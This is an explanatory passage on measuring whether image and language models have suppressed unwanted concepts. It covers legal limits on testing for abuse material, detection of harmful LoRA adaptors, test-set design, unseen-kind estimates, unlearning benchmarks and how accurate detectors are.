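Testing a model for lyrics or addresses can produce a few unlawful copies or disclosures, which a careful tester can keep confidential and delete. But *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, it is unlawful even to attempt to generate child sexual abuse material, whatever the tester's intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. A provider may therefore have to show that its safeguards work against such requests without being allowed to make them.

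The EU ban doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a legitimate reason for otherwise criminal conduct. Recital 13 includes red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in this exception when the purpose is to check compliance with the ban. But the defence has to come from national law, so a tester in a country without one can't rely on recital 13, and recital 15 leaves criminal prosecution open.

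Article 5 has no equivalent exception for intimate images of adults. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a system reaches the market, but that exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions or audits of a released product. The safest approach is to work with adult volunteers who explicitly consent to the pictures. However, a good result with volunteers' uploaded photographs doesn't show that the product protects famous people, because an image model may be able to generate a celebrity's face from a name alone and won't be able to do that for a volunteer.

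In November 2025 the UK government proposed a more direct solution through its Crime and Policing Bill. The proposal would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The protection would apply only to authorised testers who keep to the conditions. Before starting, a tester in the UK would have to confirm that the powers are in force and that their authorisation covers the planned work.

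Without authorisation, a developer can still test some parts of a product separately. It could run the input filter on written requests with the image generator disconnected, so that no request can produce an image, though it would need legal advice on the wording of the requests. It could also measure how readily the model generates adult sexual content, but this is indirect evidence at best. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data didn't fully prevent abuse material, because a model can combine what it has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography.

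### Assessment without generation

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, tried to test models without generating any images. They studied LoRA adaptors, small files that specialise an existing image model by changing its weights. Websites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face distribute these adaptors, and offenders have made some that target particular children. The researchers asked whether a website could recognise an adaptor trained on abuse material before anyone downloaded it.

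Their method, Gaussian probing, starts from random noise, as an image generator does, but uses no prompt. The adapted model processes the noise over a series of denoising steps. At each step, the program records activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its output. It averages them over T steps and m samples of noise:

signature = (1 / mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adaptor, νⱼ is the j-th noise sample, and Hₜ is the activations at step t. The program never decodes the result into a picture. A classifier then learns which signatures go with which kind of training data, using adaptors of known type.

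The method runs much of the computation that normally produces an image. The researchers treat it as non-generative because nobody renders the image, but a tester would still need to check that it also counts as non-generative under local law.

To find out what the classifier was detecting, they first trained 1,000 adaptors on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the datasets and training settings. They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier based on compressed adaptor weights. When they held back entire datasets for testing, the weight-based classifier did better on two of the three image models. But it could also tell apart two harmless datasets, or two pornographic ones, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of sexual content. On those two models, Gaussian probing was good at separating harmless datasets from pornographic ones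 but close to chance at telling apart datasets of the same kind. On the third, SDXL, it seemed to use both sexual content and differences between datasets.

A second experiment used about 1,000 adaptors from CivitAI. The pornographic ones tended to have larger weight changes, which are an easy shortcut for a classifier, but one that an uploader can easily disguise. The researchers rescaled the changes in every layer to the same size and measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random pornographic adaptor above a random harmless one. The weight-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

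In the main test, authorised organisations held the adaptors specialised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers never possessed them. Gaussian probing identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adaptors on the first two models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing constraints limited the researchers to 4 samples of noise per adaptor instead of 512. It also flagged roughly 2–4% of the adult adaptors, though some of these may have been trained on abuse material.

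These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even if the 18 adaptors were a random sample of all such adaptors, finding all 18 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. For 74 out of 74, the limit is about 4%. The researchers describe the results as evidence that the categories are separable in their data and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

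False alarms could be a bigger problem for a large website. Suppose it receives 100,000 adaptors in a month, 100 of them trained on abuse material, and the method catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,100 adaptors, and about 9% of those would be harmful. Normally a reviewer could check each one by generating a few pictures, but generating abuse material could be a crime. The website would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description, or withhold many harmless files.

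The test also checks only whether someone trained an adaptor directly on abuse material, so it may miss a harmful ability that comes from combining several adaptors or merging models. Rescaling was the only evasion the researchers tried. They leave open whether a similar method could assess a base model without any adaptor, as a developer would need to do to check its own model after suppressing this material.

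## Building a test set when the concept is given only by examples

The studio in the running example sent 40 pictures and no written description. Before the company can count how often its service draws the character, it has to decide what counts as the character, and the pictures alone don't determine that. All 40 show the same figure in a red costume, in the studio's usual style, so they fit "this character", "anything in this studio's style" and "anyone in a red costume" equally well. Any finite set of examples has this problem, because someone can always write a broader rule that covers all of them.

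The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose the company generates 1,000 pictures after changing the model, and 2 show the character, 80 show someone in a red costume and 150 share the studio's style. The hit rate is 0.2%, 8% or 15%, depending on which of these the rule counts as hits.

### What the examples leave open

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. One is to undo the effect of training on the given examples, which they call untraining. The other is to remove the whole concept that the examples represent, and they would reserve "unlearning" for this. Their example is a model trained to recognise shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises circles, because the training data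 contain plenty of others, but it fails on the star, because other stars are rare. A model that had lost the concept "circle or star" would fail on every circle and star.

For the second goal, the right comparison is a never-taught model, trained without any example of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a developer may be unable to list all those examples, and that a partial forget set can fit more than one concept. The studio's 40 pictures are a partial set. *From Domains to Instances* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, defines an ideal forget set as the real training examples plus everything else that carries the same information. This definition helps with a sentence and its paraphrases. With pictures, someone still has to decide whether a picture of the character from behind, or of the character as a plastic toy, carries the same information as a film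 still.

Cooper and colleagues use Spiderman to show that a definition can be too narrow or too broad. Targeting only the in-copyright pictures misses photographs of people in costume. A definition based on elements of the design, such as red and blue clothing, may suppress other superheroes and parodies of Spiderman, which US law sometimes permits as fair use. A list of elements also doesn't carry over to other works, because copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and harmless with another.

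The same question arises with private photographs. If a woman asks a developer to delete pictures of her, the request might cover only portraits, or family photographs too, or even street scenes where she is in the background. In AI safety, Cooper and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, so it's unclear which knowledge counts as dangerous.

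The labels in a test set should record only whether the character appears in a picture, and lawyers can consider the permitted uses separately. People can usually tell by looking whether a picture shows Spiderman, but they can't tell from the picture alone whether a parody is fair use, because that depends partly on what someone does with it.

### Rival definitions and borderline cases

The company first writes down every definition that fits the 40 pictures and that someone might plausibly have meant. It then looks for pictures that some of those definitions include and others exclude.

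| Test picture | Target is the character | Target is the studio's style | Target is red costumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character in its red costume, studio style | Block | Block | Block |
| The character in a blue raincoat, studio style | Block | Block | Allow |
| A fan's pencil sketch of the character | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Another character in green, studio style | Allow | Block | Allow |
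| A photograph of a firefighter in red | Allow | Allow | Block |

All 40 of the studio's pictures belong in the first row, where the definitions agree, so 40 more like them wouldn't help the company choose between the definitions. It would help to ask the studio whether the raincoat picture should be blocked and whether the picture of the other character should be. If the studio wants the first blocked and the second allowed, only the first definition fits. The studio may ask for more than the company is willing to suppress, such as the studio's general style, so the company makes the final decision and records its reasons.

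In this case the studio confirms that it means the character. The company writes a definition, about a paragraph long, that describes the character's face, proportions and costume and specifies how many of these a picture must show. Several people then independently label borderline pictures using only the definition. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague to give a reliable hit rate.

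Simple agreement can flatter the definition, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people label 200 borderline pictures. Both say "yes" to 60 and "no" to 100, and they disagree on the other 40, each saying "yes" to 20. They agree on 80% of the pictures. Each says "yes" 40% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

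The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the overall figure. Say the 200 pictures comprise 50 each of redrawn costumes, fan sketches, back views and photographs of people dressed as the character. The labellers agree on 46 of the redrawn costumes, 45 of the fan sketches and 44 of the back views, but only 25 of the photographs, so the definition evidently leaves unclear whether a person in costume counts. A majority vote would hide this. When the company asks, the studio says it doesn't object to people in costume, so the company adds a sentence to the definition. New labellers then repeat the exercise on new pictures, because the first two have already discussed the old ones. The company reports the agreement for each kind of picture alongside the final results.

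### Variants and near-misses

A test set needs variants, which the product should block even though they look unlike the supplied examples. Otherwise, a filter that recognises only those 40 pictures would pass. The set also needs near-misses, which the product should allow even though they look similar to the examples, so that a filter that blocks every cartoon in red would fail.

*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing concept erasure methods often leave traces of the target or damage concepts that merely resemble it. Its own method uses a language model to produce two lists: other concepts that refer to the same thing, which should be erased along with the target, and similar but distinct concepts, which should be kept. A tester can make the same two lists, as *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does with broader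 and narrower concepts such as "vehicle" and "red car". It's best not to reuse the lists the developer used to build the method, since the method will probably do well on those.

The company has no name to give a language model, so it works from its written definition of the character and changes one feature at a time. For variants, it keeps the character and changes the medium, pose, clothing, age or lighting. For near-misses, it keeps the red costume and changes the face, keeps the general body shape and changes the species, or asks for the studio's other characters. If the product blocks the character in red but allows it in blue, the company knows that colour is the cause, which would be much harder to tell if the pictures differed in several ways.

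Each variant then becomes several prompts for the image service. The company keeps a group only if it meets the 5% minimum already set for the original model. The company can also use the near-misses to check whether lost abilities stay within its limit.

### Holding out whole groups

The company also needs to know how its measures handle kinds of pictures that the studio didn't think to send. It can test this by building the filter from some of the 40 pictures and trying it on the rest. Choosing the held-out pictures at random, as machine-learning developers often do, makes the test too easy here. If the studio took five frames from the same scene, a random split will probably put some in each part, and the filter will only have to recognise a near-copy of a picture it was built from.

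Holding out whole groups avoids this. Suppose the 40 pictures are 16 film stills, 12 comic panels, 7 photographs of toys and 5 posters. The company builds the filter without any comic panels, tests it on all 12, and then does the same for each of the other three groups.

| Held-out pictures | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Random, eight at a time | 38 of 40 |
| All film stills | 15 of 16 |
| All comic panels | 7 of 12 |
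| All photographs of toys | 2 of 7 |
| All posters | 5 of 5 |

In this invented example, the filter recognises an estimated 95% of the character's appearances when pictures are held out at random. When whole media are held out, it recognises 29 of 40, or 73%, and misses mostly toys and comics. The finished filter will use all 40 pictures, so it should do better on those media. But the lower figure is a better guide to how it will handle media missing from the examples, such as embroidery or stained glass.

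The company repeats the exercise with groups defined by pose and by source, since a filter that works on a new medium may still fail on a back view. Source matters because pictures from one film or one artist share details that nobody thinks to list. Cooper and colleagues warn that a technique that suppresses pictures similar to one image of Mickey Mouse may not work for another image of him. If the budget allows, the company should also redo the change to the model's weights without each held-out group, then prompt the model for that group.

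The final results should show each group separately, with the number of pictures in it. If the character appears in none of 900 film-style pictures but in 10 of 100 pencil sketches, the overall hit rate is 1%. Neither group has that rate, and it would have been higher if the company had written more prompts for sketches. An overall rate still matters for the ordinary-user claim, but only if the mix of prompts resembles real use.

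### Estimating what the examples miss

Hold-outs test how well a filter generalises beyond the groups it has seen, but they don't show how much of the concept lies outside all the groups. That share can be estimated with a simple method. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) traces the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is now usually named after both of them.

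The company sorts the 40 pictures into kinds, such as "film still, face to the viewer" or "toy, seen from the side". Suppose it finds 18 kinds, of which 9 appear once, 5 appear twice and 4 appear more often. By the Good-Turing estimate, 22.5% of the character's occurrences belong to kinds that are not among the 40 pictures. This is the number of kinds that appear exactly once divided by the number of pictures, or 9/40.

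This works because we can treat each picture in turn as if it were the next one. If we set a picture aside, its kind is missing from the other 39 exactly when it is the only picture of its kind. This is true of 9 of the 40 pictures, which suggests that the next picture has about a 9 in 40 chance of being a new kind.

The algebra gives the same answer. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all occurrences, then in n independent draws

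expected Good-Turing estimate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and expected unseen share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The two differ only in the exponent, because the estimate describes a sample with one fewer picture. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but by at most 1/n, which is 2.5 percentage points for 40 pictures.

Chance is a much larger source of error. Chang and colleagues give an approximate 95% confidence interval,

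N₁/n ± 1.96 · √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. For the company's pictures this runs from about 1% to 44%. The interval relies on an approximation that improves with larger samples, though it did well in their simulations with equally common kinds. A stricter guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes from earlier work, holds for any mixture of kinds, but with 40 pictures its margin is 83 percentage points either way, which rules out almost nothing. Cutting that margin to 10 points would take about 2,600 pictures.

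One example of a kind may also be too few to build or test a filter. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from missing kinds to kinds with too few examples to rely on. Turing's method estimates the share of occurrences that belong to kinds seen exactly once as 2N₂/n, which here is 25%. Together with the estimate for missing kinds, this means that nearly half of the character's occurrences may belong to kinds for which the company has at most one picture.

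### Why supplied examples break the assumption

The estimate assumes that the 40 pictures are independent draws from the occurrences the company cares about. A studio is unlikely to choose its pictures that way, and its choices can push the estimate in either direction. If it sends two frames from every scene, no kind appears only once, and the estimate falls to zero no matter how much is missing. If it sends one picture of every kind it can think of, all 40 kinds appear once, and the estimate is 100% even if the collection is nearly complete. The company can also distort the estimate by changing how finely it sorts the pictures into kinds, so it should define the kinds before counting.

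Even a random sample from the studio's archive would describe the wrong population, since the test concerns what the image service draws. The company can get a better sample by running the original model without the filter on prompts typical of real use, taking one picture per prompt, and having people pick out the ones that show the character. If 5% do, 8,000 prompts produce about 400 such pictures. Suppose 12 kinds of picture appear once in that sample and 8 appear twice. Then an estimated 3% of the service's pictures of the character are of kinds missing from the sample, with an interval from 0.4% to 5.6%. This estimate covers only ordinary use, because a determined user's prompts would produce a different mix of kinds.

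Sampling from the model also shows which kinds of pictures it draws. *Confess What You Know* (2026), a study of factual unlearning in language models, finds that unlearning goes wrong when the forget set leaves out things the model has learned or includes things it never learned. Similarly, the studio may have sent kinds of pictures that the company's model never draws, and a hit rate of zero on those wouldn't show that suppression worked.

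If a company keeps adding pictures until the estimate looks low enough, each check is another chance for it to be misled by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester looks. The paper explains the limit using a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind has fallen below some value u. In the simplest version, each picture of a familiar kind multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u, and each new kind multiplies it by u. If the true chance is still u or higher, the bets don't make money on average, and the probability of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20.

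With u = 1%, the gambler reaches the target after 302 familiar pictures in a row, counting from a starting point chosen in advance. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that unseen kinds make up less than 1% of occurrences. A gambler who starts while new kinds are still common loses almost everything, so Li and colleagues spread the bets over many starting points and bet sizes. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, where the kinds were types of failure, their limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one valid for only a single check. They can also adjust for a sample drawn from the wrong population, but only if the tester knows how the two populations differ, and nobody knows that for pictures chosen by a studio.

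### From a request to a forget set: CleanSlate

The examples that define a concept often also serve as the forget set, so choosing them badly can spoil both the suppression and the test. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for text. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, tests which data a developer should give to the unlearning method when asked to stop a language model reproducing a song or book. It contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts.

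The model should stop reciting the text but still know about it. A model that has unlearned the first Harry Potter book should no longer continue its sentences word for word, but it should still know that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs. To test for recitation, the researchers slid a window along each work, prompted the model with 100 characters, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 100. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

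The researchers tested six models with between 7 and 32 billion weights: Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-9B. For each model, they requested the suppression of 50 works that it could recite, or 38 for Olmo-3-7B, which could recite fewer. Four procedures, which they call curators, then chose the forget set. Two searched different parts of the Olmo 3 training data using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The third, Infini-gram, looked for the longest exact matches. The fourth, called "evaluation-aware", skipped the search and used the same passages on which the researchers would test the model.

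The table shows average results with SimNPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the forget set's text. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

| Curator | Requested text suppressed | Other text suppressed | Questions about the works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
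| Infini-gram, later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, the searches removed about a fifth of the extractable passages from the requested works, and a slightly larger share of those from works that nobody had asked to suppress. The results varied widely between models. With the first curator, suppression of the requested text ranged from 1.0% on Olmo-3-7B to 43.1% on Olmo-3-32B.

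The results were weak partly because a song's text is scattered. Jha and colleagues found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection. Elsewhere, its lines turned up in a computer program, an answer on a programming website and a review of a sandwich. Some lyrics are also older than the song itself. "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, quotes a poem from 1910. A search can miss many of these sources, and the ones it finds also contain unrelated text. Another reason is that, for the four models outside the Olmo family, the researchers were searching another developer's training data.

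The unlearning method also affected the results. On the three models where the researchers tried several methods, the first curator's forget sets suppressed 10.5% of the requested text with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the correct next token has a lower score. It also went through the forget set twice, while SimNPO went through it once, which may explain part of the gap. The evaluation-aware forget sets were also 3 to 25 times as large as the first curator's, so they led to more training.

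The evaluation-aware curator suppressed nearly everything requested, but it also suppressed 86.3% of the extractable text from other works, and Llama's score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell from about 65% to 27%. UNDIAL with the same kind of forget set left average ability almost unchanged on three models, so the loss of general ability depended heavily on the method. Changing the method did little to prevent the loss of other works, since UNDIAL still suppressed 84.1% of their extractable text.

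Songs share phrases, which probably accounts for some of this damage. The retain set may have contributed too. The researchers gave every method the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages to preserve, so the models weren't trained to keep other lyrics. Including other songs might have helped, though they didn't test this. In the running example, the company can likewise put some near-misses, such as the studio's other characters, in its retain set, provided it tests the model on different ones.

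### Tuning to the test

The evaluation-aware curator scored 99.4% on passages that were in the forget set. This shows that unlearning can suppress the text it receives, but is weaker evidence about other ways of asking, such as a longer opening extract or a translation. Jha and colleagues therefore treat this curator as a check on the benchmark rather than a practical method. Developers who train a filter on 40 pictures and then report that it blocks all 40 are also testing on their training examples, but they usually don't say so.

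Scores can be inflated even if no test picture enters the training data. Suppose the company tests 20 filter settings on the same 100 pictures of the character, and each setting has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best setting will, by luck, miss only about 5 pictures on average. If the company picks that setting and reports a 5% miss rate, the filter will still miss about 10% of new pictures of the character.

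The remedy is to keep a final test set that nobody uses to make decisions about the filter. The company can use the studio's 40 pictures and one batch of variants and near-misses to build the filter and compare settings. For the final test, it collects other pictures from sources that don't appear in the first batch, has new people write the prompts, and keeps both away from the engineers. It runs this test once, after the settings are final. If the product fails and the engineers look at the failures to repair them, those pictures join the first batch, and the company needs a new final set before it can claim that the repair worked.

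## Deciding whether an output contains the undesired material

The company in the running example now has a set of prompts and a written definition of the character, and it has to apply the definition to thousands of pictures. A detector is any classifier, matching rule or human procedure that does this. Its sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of pictures containing the material that are flagged. Its specificity is the share of other pictures that are not flagged. Most automatic detectors give each picture a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a picture is flagged. Raising the threshold usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

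To measure either number, the tester compares the detector with people who apply the written definition without knowing which model made each picture.

### Unsafe images

Papers on erasing nudity usually grade their results with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. Testers choose which body parts count and the minimum score required, and these choices differ between papers. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a clothed person with bare feet could count as nudity. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only female breasts, genitals and the anus, so its nudity rates aren't comparable with those in the first paper.

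*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the nudity detector NudeNet on labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion with no suppression applied. NudeNet found only 57% of the nude pictures. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that really were nude, was 99.6%, but half the test pictures were nude. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the pictures without nudity. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 70% for a model that draws nudity in 1% of its pictures.

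*VisualErase* found that NudeNet overcounted nudity in images from a model that had undergone concept erasure. After an attack meant to bring nudity back, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases at a threshold of 0.45. No cases met a stricter rule that required recognisable anatomy. NudeNet's false alarms included blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets.

The stricter rule combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that can answer written questions about a picture. LlavaGuard has to answer yes, by a set margin, to one question about visible anatomy and another about the composition as a whole. Either its answer about anatomy must also be especially clear, or NudeNet's confidence must be at least 0.70. On 83 labelled examples, the rule found 15 of the 19 positives and flagged none of the 64 negatives. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the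 thresholds using the same 83 examples. Even without that problem, 15 out of 19 is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 54% and 94%. The researchers were also evaluating their own method, and a rule that misses some positives to avoid false alarms makes that method look better.

Other classifiers cover unsafe content more broadly. One is Q16, which is built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In Liu and colleagues' test, Q16 detected under 6% of the generated pictures containing nudity. Kil and colleagues use NudeNet for nudity, with its threshold raised to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, and use Q16 only for other harmful content. They caution that when two detectors rank methods differently, that alone doesn't show which detector is right about a given picture.

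*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) compares four safety classifiers on the same outputs of an image model. The share of pictures flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. But all four ranked models in the same order when the models were trained on similar amounts of data with different shares of unsafe pictures. A detector may therefore show which of two models is safer even when its absolute rates are unreliable. This doesn't help the company much, because it has promised an absolute rate of at most 0.1%.

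Some researchers use a general-purpose vision-language model as the judge. *CGCE* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to decide whether each picture is unsafe and describes this as a human-aligned evaluation. But a picture can show nudity without being unsafe. For example, one of the paper's test prompts is for a historical painting of the philosopher Diogenes, who has given up even his clothes. A judge could reasonably call the painting safe while NudeNet correctly flags it. To find out whether a judge agrees with people, researchers need to compare the judge's labels with people's labels on the pictures being evaluated, using the same definition for both.

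For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five students labelled nudity in 2,000 pictures from each of ten models or methods. Their labels supported the automatic detector's result that the paper's method reduced nudity more than its competitors did. This is good evidence that the method does better, but measuring the detector's sensitivity and specificity requires comparing its label for each picture with the students' label.

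### Characters, faces and styles

CLIP can score how well a phrase matches a picture by converting both to lists of numbers and comparing them. Liu and colleagues found that these scores overlapped heavily between pictures with and without nudity, and between pictures with and without Van Gogh's style, so no threshold separated them well. Having CLIP choose which of two phrases fits a picture better worked for some targets. With "church" and "bird", it was right about 99% of generated pictures, but the pictures without churches showed things like aeroplanes, cats and chairs, which are easier to tell from a church than a castle would be. With "nude" and "properly dressed", it identified 99% of the nude pictures but, according to the published figures, also labelled about 44% of the others as nude.

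The company has no name for the character, so it would have to compare each output with the studio's 40 pictures. CLIP mostly captures the general content of a picture, so a different cartoon figure in a red costume might also score high. The near-misses in the test set show how often this happens.

A classifier trained on labelled pictures can be more precise, but it may do worse on generated pictures than on photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier of everyday objects, found 98% of the parachutes in one set of real pictures but 70% of those in generated pictures. Having to give every picture a label from a fixed list also causes false alarms. The classifier used in *VisualErase* often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and ordinary fish as tench, a freshwater fish that the researchers were trying to erase. The paper presents the tench results as examples and does not report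 detailed rates.

Object detectors search a picture for whatever the tester names. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used one called GroundingDINO, which found the target in 96.1% of the original model's pictures. This suggests that it seldom misses a clear example, but a detector that flagged every picture would have scored 100%. Testing GroundingDINO on pictures without the target would show how often it raises false alarms.

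To detect real people, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GIPHY's celebrity detector. It reports that some competing methods did well partly because they drew no face at all. A tester can show the difference by reporting how many pictures contain the target's face, another face or no face.

Style is harder to judge because some common measures don't detect it. Farashah and colleagues follow earlier work in comparing outputs before and after erasure with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A large difference might mean that the style has gone or that the picture is ruined, so they also measure the change in outputs for prompts naming other artists, which should stay the same. When one method, SAFREE, erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average difference was larger for the other artists' prompts (0.49) than for Van Gogh prompts (0.41).

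People are usually the best detectors of a cartoon character or a style, but someone looking for a rare target in hundreds of pictures tends to start overlooking it. To measure this, the company can mix in pictures that it knows show the character and count how many the labellers miss. It should also shuffle together pictures from the original and changed models, so that the labellers' expectations about the change don't affect their labels.

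### Copied text and pictures

In *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that infringement can include near-duplicates, imitated styles and other very similar outputs, as well as direct copies. The detectors in this part detect only copies of a particular work, whether or not the copying is lawful.

An exact-match detector for text searches the output for any run of words, of some minimum length, that also appears in the protected work. With a five-word minimum, common phrases will cause many false alarms, while with a 50-word minimum, a few small changes can hide a copy. For example, if a model reproduces a 100-word passage but changes every tenth word, the longest exact run is nine words, so a detector with a 50-word minimum misses the copy.

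A near-verbatim detector allows for such changes. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The passage above has an edit distance of 10 words out of 100, so a rule that accepts differences of up to 15% would flag it. The tester should first remove differences in capital letters, punctuation and line breaks, which otherwise make copies look less similar than they are. Neither kind of matching reliably finds translations or close paraphrases.

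Pictures seldom match exactly, because even a small crop or brightness change alters most of the pixels. Image copy detection uses a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. In training, developers crop, recolour and compress pictures, and the network learns to produce similar lists for the original and its altered versions. CLIP might also give similar lists to two different photographs of the same tower, while a good copy detector should give them dissimilar ones. A copy detector therefore suits a photographer who wants to know whether a model reproduces her photographs, but it would probably miss the studio's character in a new pose.

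The threshold has to depend on how many works the tester is checking. Suppose a detector wrongly matches one in a million pairs of unrelated pictures. A false match is very unlikely when the tester compares an output with a single protected picture, but the chance of at least one rises to 63% when the tester compares it with a million, if the errors are independent. A tester with a large collection can set the threshold by comparing unrelated pictures with the whole collection, then have people examine the matches above it.

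### Private data

A match is harder to interpret when the material is a phone number or a diagnosis, because the model may have reproduced a record, inferred the value from other information, or produced it by chance.

What a detector finds depends on its matching rule. A pattern that flags anything shaped like a phone number will also flag invented numbers. Matching the output against a list of real records leaves only correct values, provided the tester first puts dates and phone numbers into a standard format. For addresses, the tester also has to decide how many details must match. A surname and town may fit dozens of people, while a full name, street and house number will usually fit one household.

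To estimate how many matches are coincidences, the tester can work out how often a guess would be right. Suppose a model can infer all but the last four digits of a person's phone number and picks those at random. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct. If the tester asks for 1,000 people's numbers ten times each, about one of the 10,000 answers will be right by luck. If 40 are right, guessing can't plausibly explain most of them.

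This calculation doesn't work for a diagnosis, because some diagnoses are common and a person's age or address can make them more likely. The best comparison is a never-taught model. If none is available, the tester can ask the same question about invented people of the same age in the same area. Suppose the model answers "diabetes" 30% of the time for the invented people and 32% of the time for a real patient who has diabetes. Inference from her age and area could account for nearly all the correct answers about her. If the model answered "diabetes" 95% of the time for her, it probably learned something about her in particular, perhaps from a source other than her medical record. The tester also has to check that the prompt didn't contain the answer.

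Which cases count depends on the claim being tested. If a model correctly infers a patient's diagnosis from other data, that doesn't refute a developer's claim to have removed the influence of the patient's record, but it does refute a claim that users won't receive people's diagnoses. The patient's privacy suffers in much the same way whether the model remembered the diagnosis or inferred it. Reporting the number of remembered and inferred diagnoses separately lets readers evaluate both claims.

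### Correcting the observed rate

If a tester knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the observed rate for its errors. The flagged pictures are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

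In the running example, the company tests an early version of the changed model with the output filter off. Its detector flags 30 of 1,000 pictures. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. About 13 of the 1,000 pictures show the character. The detector finds 10 of them and wrongly flags about 20 others.

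The correction also removes most of the threshold's effect. The table shows hypothetical results for the same detector on the same 1,000 pictures at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pictures flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 111 | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 30 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.998 | 9 | 1.3% |

Without the correction, the company could report a rate of 11%, 3% or 0.9% by changing the threshold. So it fixes the threshold before the test, using pictures that aren't in the test.

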